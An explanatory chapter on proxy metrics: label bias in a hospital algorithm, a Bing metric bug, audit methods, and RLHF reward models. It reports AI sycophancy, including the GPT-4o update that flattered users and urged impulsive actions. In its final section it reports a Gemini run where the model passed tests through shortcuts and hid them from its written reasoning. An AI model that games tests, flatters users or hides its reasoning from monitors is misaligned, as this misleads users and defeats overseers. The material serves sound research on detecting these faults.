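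The researchers then compared the scores with illness, which they measured by counting active chronic conditions in the medical records. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients were also sicker by measures such as blood pressure and blood sugar. They generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that this gap reflects barriers such as transport and work, along with discrimination and mistrust of the health system. An algorithm that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

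To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the group automatically identified for enrolment from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The study didn't test explanations, but they would probably have listed earlier diagnoses, medications, hospital stays and costs. The hospital knew all of these before the prediction, and each is a plausible reason to expect someone to need care. Removing past costs, which a sharp reviewer might have objected to, would have left the label unchanged, so the model would still have predicted spending from the other inputs. Race couldn't appear in the explanations because it wasn't an input.

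The doctors who reviewed individual patients corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that could easily be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have raised the share to 26.9%. The doctors saw patients' records and claims, not explanations of the algorithm, so this is only indirect evidence about how much explanations would have helped.

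Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label, and looked at the patients whom each model scored at or above the 97th percentile:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
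| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first row and the last, even though each model predicted the other models' labels reasonably well. Comparing the models' accuracy would therefore not have suggested that the choice of label mattered much.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and calculated that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. A reviewer who checked only the inputs would therefore have missed the cause of most of the excess.

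The count of chronic conditions is a proxy too. Someone who never sees a doctor has few recorded diagnoses as well as low costs, so the count probably understates illness among people with poor access to care. The programme's designers also assume that the sickest patients will benefit most from extra help, which may not be true. An imperfect second label can still be useful if its errors differ from those of the first.

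Inputs still affect how much harm a biased label does. In the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), biased labels did more harm when other features strongly indicated which group a person belonged to, and removing those features could reduce the harm. On two datasets whose features gave little indication of group membership, even the most biased labels did not significantly change the paper's measure of unfairness. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) analyses a model that perfectly predicts a biased label. The model's bias depends partly on how much the label favours one group and partly on how well an application's features reveal the applicant's group. The paper proposes describing each application with an interpretable rubric. Inspecting features can therefore limit the damage, but in the hospital's case leaving out race was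 not enough, because the claims reflected how much care people had received.

### A bug that improved the metrics

A metric can also fail when none of the features looks wrong. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave users very poor search results. The number of distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. Two of Bing's main long-term goals were to increase its share of all search queries and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a large improvement by the closest short-term measures.

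When a bug broke the search engine's ranking, people searched more because they hadn't found what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads had become more relevant relative to the results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere. An explanation of the broken ranking might have helped an engineer find the bug, but it would not have shown that the company was counting a user's second attempt at a search as a gain.

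The paper found the fault in the metric by breaking it into parts:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an experiment, the number of users in each group depends on how the engineers divided them, so it says nothing about which version is better. More sessions per user is a good sign, because satisfied people come back. More queries per session is usually a bad sign, because it suggests that people are struggling to find an answer. (Fewer isn't always good, since some people give up.)

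Suppose the average user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, or 20 queries. After a bug, this becomes 9.6 sessions with 2.3 queries each, or about 22. The total can mislead because queries are up by 10% even though people are visiting less often. Kohavi and colleagues recommend sessions per user as the key metric to increase, and would count a rise in revenue as a success only if measures like this one don't fall.

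Some surprising revenue increases are real. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a later textbook with the same title as the paper, Kohavi recalls a new layout for ad titles on Bing that raised revenue by 12%, which set off an alarm for suspiciously high revenue. The increase was worth more than $100 million a year in the United States, and the main measures of user experience showed no significant harm. Bing repeated the experiment several times and kept getting the increase. Judged by revenue alone, both the layout and the bug would have looked like improvements, and the bug would have looked like the larger one.

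### Checks that bring in outside information

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide based on work with dozens of organisations, says that no basic check will reveal when an algorithm has the wrong target. A person has to state what the algorithm should ideally predict and compare its scores with that. The first step is to find out what it actually predicts, which can take some effort. In the guide's example, the team using an algorithm says it predicts "risk", and only the developer's promotional materials show that "risk" means costs.

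A news site already knows that its model predicts clicks. It can choose among several ways to find out how far clicks differ from satisfaction:

| Check | Fault it can catch | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second label | High scores that don't go with the true goal, or do so only for some groups | Errors that both labels share | Finding or collecting the label |
| Survey of a random sample | Regret that leaves no trace in behaviour | Harm that people don't notice or report | Many requests for each answer |
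| Guardrail metric, which a launch must not worsen | A gain on the target that damages something else the site tracks | Slow or small harm | Larger tests and false alarms |
| Long-running comparison group | Readers leaving over months | Changes in what publishers write | Delay, and some users kept on what may be a worse ranking |

To audit the click model with a second label, the site could ask people to read a random sample of articles at each level of predicted click-through rate (CTR) and judge whether each delivers what its headline promises. If these judgements matched readers' satisfaction, 70% of the articles with a predicted CTR of 4% would pass, compared with 30% of those with a predicted CTR of 6%. Detecting this gap would take about 17 articles at each level, by the earlier formula for test sizes. The audit would reveal the problem even if nobody had thought of clickbait.

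This simple version would have missed the fault in the hospital's algorithm, because sicker patients did tend to get higher scores. The gap appeared only when the researchers separated patients by race. Someone has to choose which groups to compare, and explanations can help. If they repeatedly highlight "won't believe", the site can compare articles with and without the phrase at the same predicted click rate.

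Real audits usually need more than a few dozen items because the differences are smaller. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audits labels that a language model gave to LinkedIn job postings, such as whether a job was remote, for use in analysing pay. Reading 350 postings by hand was enough to show that missed cases caused about 91% of the bias in one set of labels, and reading 650 didn't change the conclusion. In another set, missed cases caused only about half of the bias, so the second round of reading had to cover both kinds of error.

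In the same paper, the person reading the postings doesn't see the pay, because high pay may make them more inclined to call a job remote. For the same reason, people who judge a site's articles shouldn't see the click rates or the model's scores.

The site also has to account for how it chose which articles to audit. Suppose it audits all 100 of its highest-scoring articles and 30 pass, then audits 90 of the other 900 and 63 pass. The plain average is 93 out of 190, or 49%. But each of the 90 represents ten articles, so the best estimate for the whole site is 660 out of 1,000, or 66%. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* shows that ignoring this kind of selection can leave an estimate biased no matter how many audits people carry out.

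A survey is more independent of the original label than another record of behaviour would be. Clicks and reading time can both be high for an article that people regret reading, just as costs and diagnoses can both be low for a patient who can't get to a doctor. Platforms have already had problems with survey wording and low response rates, so the site might use a small survey mainly to test a second label that is easier to collect.

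Guardrails are easy to compute, but using them properly takes many users. If sessions per user average 10 a month with a standard deviation of 10, a 1% fall is 0.1 sessions. With z = 1.645, as in the earlier examples, the formula for test sizes gives 2 × 10² × (1.645 + 0.84)² / 0.1², or about 120,000 people in each group. A smaller test may find "no significant harm" only because it had too few users to detect the fall. Kohavi and colleagues report that for several of Bing's key metrics, running an experiment for longer didn't make the estimates of its effect any more precise, so the only remedy is more users. Adding guardrails also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 unrelated guardrails, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless change has a 64% chance of setting off at least one.

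Long-running comparison groups are the most direct way to see whether people leave, as Facebook's two-year test of its quality terms showed. But they don't measure how many people never join because they have heard the site is full of clickbait. Kohavi and colleagues likewise have to assume that a better search engine will attract more users.

Explanations become more useful after one of these checks has found a gap, though they aren't always needed. The hospital's records already contained a better label for every patient, so the manufacturer could retrain its algorithm without knowing which inputs carried the bias. But a news site might have only a few thousand survey answers, too few to train a good ranking model. If explanations show that the click model's highest scores come mainly from teasing phrases, the engineers can penalise those phrases and then use a new sample of answers to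 check whether readers are happier.

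## Human approval as a proxy in training language models

Companies that build chatbots have much the same problem as the news site. They want a language model to give correct and useful answers, but for most questions nobody has recorded which answers those are. People can say which of two answers they prefer, though, and *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses these preferences as the proxy metric.

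RLHF has three steps. People see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Engineers then train a *reward model* to predict those choices by giving each answer a single score. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

### From clicks to comparisons

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to question x, the loss for one comparison is

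$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\bigl(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where y⁺ is the answer the person chose and y⁻ is the other one. The σ term is the predicted probability of that choice, so this is the click model's log-loss applied to a difference between two scores.

Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but one agrees with the user's opinion, and people choose that one 60% of the time. The average loss is smallest when the agreeing answer scores ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than the other. This formula uses only how often people chose each answer, not their reasons. The click model's weight on bait headlines was +0.43 for a similar reason.

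| | News site | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| True goal | Readers who are glad they read the article | Correct and useful answers |
| Proxy metric | Clicks | Choices between answers |
| Model that predicts it | Click model | Reward model |
| What then changes | The order of the headlines | How the language model writes |
| Feature that can win unfairly | Withheld information | Padding, false confidence, flattery |

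A ranking model can only select from existing headlines, whereas RLHF changes the model that writes the text. RLHF is therefore more like the case where publishers adapt to the ranking.

To keep the language model from changing too much, engineers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the best possible result of such training:

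$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π_ref is the probability that the starting model writes the answer, π* is the probability after training, and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, a model that started out agreeing half the time will agree 60% of the time, which matches how often people preferred agreement. If β is 0.1, the score advantage of 0.41 multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 58, and the model agrees 98% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this limit, but a mild preference in the data can lead to near-constant agreement.

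### What reward models learn besides quality

Length is the best-known example. Reward models often give longer answers higher scores, and language models trained on those scores become wordy. This preference isn't purely an error, since a longer answer may well contain more of what the user needs. Lamparth and colleagues point out that features like length are partly informative about quality and correlated with one another, which makes them hard to remove cleanly.

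*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identified six features that could raise an answer's score without improving the answer. Its example is a question about a model whose accuracy was 68% before an update and should now be around 70%. The plain answer is that the user can expect around 70%.

| Feature | What changes in the answer |
|---|---|
| Padding | It gives the figure, then gives it again in other words |
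| Polished style | "Can expect" becomes "may anticipate" |
| Mirroring | It repeats the earlier 68% from the question |
| Wider scope | It adds that precision and recall are also relevant |
| Assertiveness | "Can expect" becomes "should expect" |
| Quantified uncertainty | It adds a confidence of "roughly 80–90%" |

Some of these would be improvements in other answers. For example, a range of uncertainty is useful if someone has calculated it, but misleading if the language model has made it up. One reward model in the study tended to favour answers that break a process into ordered steps, a kind of formatting that He and colleagues consider a real improvement. They were more suspicious of its preference for friendly, validating language, which might encourage *sycophancy* (flattery or undeserved agreement).

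In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices between chatbot answers. The AUC of the text-only models stayed below 0.74. Adding each answer's length, its toxicity, whether it refused the request and how closely it matched the question raised the AUC to as much as 0.84. Better prediction of people's choices doesn't settle which of these features deserve a reward. LIME and SHAP suggested that the models relied more on supportive wording and safety in context than on isolated keywords.

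Those explanations would reassure many reviewers. But if people choose some answers because they are long, a model given each answer's length will predict the choices better and also reward length. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that when a label is biased, a feature can improve predictions of the label while worsening predictions of the outcome people care about.

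### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the result, much as the weights on predicted actions shape a social media feed. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable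 answers.

Changes that look harmless individually can add up. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 0.15 higher. Adding either new signal alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.05, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.10.

A thumbs-up is better evidence than a click because it comes after the user has read the answer, but it still comes too early to judge much of the advice people ask for. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may be delighted with an encouraging reply and not find out for months whether it was good advice. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

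The checks before launch had mostly looked good. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it, but the company judged such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are similar to the signal it had just added to training. None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

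The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to test for sycophancy before releasing a model.

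This is unusually direct evidence that optimising for approval can produce unwanted behaviour in a product that had 500 million weekly users. The evidence about the thumbs data in particular is weaker, because the company called its diagnosis an early assessment and its account includes no experiment that removes only the thumbs signal.

The 2016 argument for explanations depends on people knowing something the metrics leave out, and the testers did. But their only evidence against the numbers was a feeling. An explanation showing that the new rewards favoured validation might have strengthened their case.

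### How strongly people's choices favour agreement

If people generally prefer answers that agree with them, every dataset of human choices should push language models towards sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues tested this at Meta on three datasets. HH-RLHF contains choices by paid workers who imagined they had written the requests. Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of a public website, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries, collected to study differences in values.

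A language model graded how much each answer agreed with the user, on a scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). It also judged whether the user's claim was valid, because agreeing with a correct claim isn't sycophancy. On 299 test examples, the grader's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched those of the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap (points) |
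|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The preference for agreement was modest overall and often largest where agreement was appropriate. When users made valid factual claims, this preference was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, it was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The pressure towards sycophancy is therefore concentrated in particular kinds of conversation and depends on who was choosing and what instructions they had.

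This weakens the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter, but a small average gap may still be harmful. Excluding ties, people in HH-RLHF chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, close to the 60% that rose to 98% after training in the earlier example. A good reward model could learn to reward agreement only when the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that if many of the users' claims are valid, a reward model might instead learn to reward agreement in general.

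The results are also compatible with what happened to GPT-4o. The thumbs data came from people rating answers in their own conversations. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is probably the most similar to that data, and it is the one with the large gap for invalid moral claims.

Sycophancy can also arise when engineers replace human judges with language models that follow written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small model with criteria that emphasised each value and again with criteria that suppressed it. After 1,000 training steps, the versions trained with the emphasising criteria agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained with the suppressing criteria. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the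 result does not extend to values in general. Putting a description of the user just before the question had the largest effect, increasing inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models without any training.

### Explaining a reward model

A reward model is easier to audit than a language model in one respect, because it outputs a single number. Engineers can explain that number with much the same methods they use for a predicted click rate.

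One approach is to build the explanation into the model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, called their design SARM. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on about 50 million text sequences, using activations from the middle layer of a language model. They then discarded the later layers and calculated the reward directly from the autoencoder's features:

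$$r(x,y) = \sum_i z_i w_i$$

where $z_i$ is how strongly feature i is active and $w_i$ is its weight. They learned the weights from a standard dataset of about 80,000 comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss, so nobody had to rate answers for separate qualities.

GPT-4o named the features, as it did for the headline concepts. One, which it linked to calculations and programming, had a weight of +0.0008. Another concerned ethical considerations such as privacy. An engineer can change a feature's weight without affecting the scores of answers that lack the feature. In a case study, changing the weights of some safety features shifted the scores of the intended answers and had little effect on others.

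The calculations feature raises an answer's score even if the calculations are wrong, so some other feature would have to compensate. A reviewer can at least see from the weights that technical content raises the score whether or not it is correct.

Gaebler and colleagues list several other methods, including Inverse Constitutional AI and WIMHF, that recover the principles or features a set of preferences rewards and describe them in plain language. Their own method starts with behaviours that are already specified. They converted the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, which states how the models should behave, into 329 criteria. In their experiments, a language model scored answers on 89 of these criteria and also ranked the answers. The researchers then fitted weights to predict the rankings.

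No grader can identify sycophancy from a single answer, because agreement may be sincere. Gaebler and colleagues therefore removed the user's opinion from the question, generated new answers and checked whether the substance changed. They found that the fitted weights rewarded sycophancy. When they penalised sycophancy instead, the language models they trained became much less sensitive to users' opinions, even on topics left out of training. They treat the original incentive as an example of the same label problem as the hospital's use of spending in place of illness.

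RewardExplainer takes two answers that a reward model has scored and proposes reasons for the difference in score, such as "uses more assertive wording", without needing a list of behaviours in advance. Another language model tests each reason by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The reason passes only if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. Using these results, He and colleagues trained the explainer to propose reasons that pass.

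They tested three reward models, each on 300 new pairs with three reasons per pair. On the first, the best trained explainer passed both edits 48% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for an older method that used a fixed list of attributes. Across all three reward models, the trained explainers passed 38% to 48% of the time.

More than half of the reasons therefore failed, even after training. They were much better at predicting which answer had scored higher, with 92% accuracy for the best version on the first reward model. As in the earlier tests of BERT, predicting the result well from a feature doesn't prove that the model relies on that feature, so a reviewer should insist on the test with edits.

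The six features in the earlier table came from 50 pairs scored by one of these models, RM-Mistral-7B. He and colleagues tried to remove such preferences by adding the features to answers people had rejected, then retraining the reward model to keep scoring those answers lower. On a test of resistance to superficial tricks, RM-Mistral-7B improved from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement may have come from extra data. On the sycophancy part of the test, the targeted training raised RM-Mistral-7B's score only from 77.6% to 78.6%, and another reward model's score fell from 79.5% to 77.1%.

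### When a penalty moves the problem

Lamparth and colleagues show that penalising an unwanted preference after an explanation has exposed it can push training towards a different unwanted feature. They call this *reward bias substitution*.

Suppose a language model can answer a question in three ways, and engineers subtract 2 points for every 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word):

| Answer | Tokens | Original score | Score with penalty | Correct |
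|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with caveats | 300 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 70% |
| Short, with caveats | 150 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 70% |
| Short, stated as certain | 150 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 55% |

Before the penalty, the long answer has the highest score. The engineers want the short answer with caveats to rank first, but the penalty puts the short, overconfident answer first. The reward model already scores certainty one point above caution in short answers, but this doesn't affect which answer ranks first as long as the long answer outscores both.

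The researchers produced a similar effect in real training. They used a small Llama model from Meta and a widely used type of reward model, with no length penalty, a moderate one or a strong one, and ran each version four times. These are the averages:

| | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answer (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
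| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Anyone who checked only those two measures would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

The cause of the damage is less certain. Caveats take up space, so a length penalty discourages them regardless of how the reward model scores confidence. The 15-point loss in accuracy also seems large next to a 0.04 rise in confidence, and shorter answers may have left the model less room to work out the facts. Either way, fixing one visible fault created another that the usual checks missed.

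Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. In the three-answer example, training with the penalty successfully shifts the model to the short answer with caveats if the starting model never states guesses as certain, but produces the overconfident answer if it sometimes does. The reward model, the penalty and the test answers are the same in both cases, so every test score is the same too.

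A published correction for length shows how a fixed test can mislead. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models. When they pooled answers to all the questions in one set, as is usual, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037, which would suggest that the bias was nearly removed. However, RLHF depends on differences between answers to the same question. Among those answers, the correlation became negative for the four strongest reward models, and for three of them it was further from zero than before the correction.

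The researchers propose that engineers use the corrected reward model to train or select real answers, starting from at least two different language models. Engineers should then measure correctness and features they didn't target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The team surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward models, and none reported enough to establish success by this standard. The corrections may still have worked. Twelve of the works showed that the trained language model had improved overall, but not whether another bias had grown.

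Penalising one behaviour doesn't always shift the problem to another. Gaebler and colleagues found that changing the reward for one behaviour left most others largely unchanged. For example, changing a model's political lean had little effect on how harmful its answers were. Their training was gentler because it imitated the highest-scoring answer from a fixed pool instead of repeatedly generating and scoring new ones. Their reward also controlled many other behaviours separately.

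Explanations can help engineers decide which side effects to measure. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the question. A length penalty might therefore encourage endorsement. Sycophancy did not change significantly in their own training experiment, so a correlation like this is only a reason to check. After any correction, engineers should explain scores for answers from the newly trained model, because the old answers may contain few examples of its new behavior.

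### Explanations that models write themselves

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning seems to be the most convenient kind of explanation, because a reviewer can read it directly. When a model takes a shortcut on a programming task, such as making the tests pass without solving the problem, the shortcut often appears in its reasoning.

Google accidentally penalised such admissions in one training run. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, reported that a penalty for shortcuts had also affected the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26%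 more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. The number it admitted fell from about 89 to 80, while the number it took silently rose from 11 to 46. A reviewer who counted only admissions would have seen a slight improvement.

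This was one small run, and Google says it wasn't part of any production model. But in a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in this run. Written reasoning remained a fairly useful check, since the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end.

The penalty had turned the model's reasoning into a training target. Admissions of shortcuts became another proxy metric, which a model can reduce without taking fewer shortcuts. Google therefore avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning. Engineers can still use that reasoning to find shortcuts and repair the tests that allowed them.

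Training on feature attributions would carry the same risk. Suppose the news site penalised its click model whenever an explanation listed "won't believe". The phrase would disappear from the explanations, but the model might learn to spot teasing headlines by their pronouns instead.
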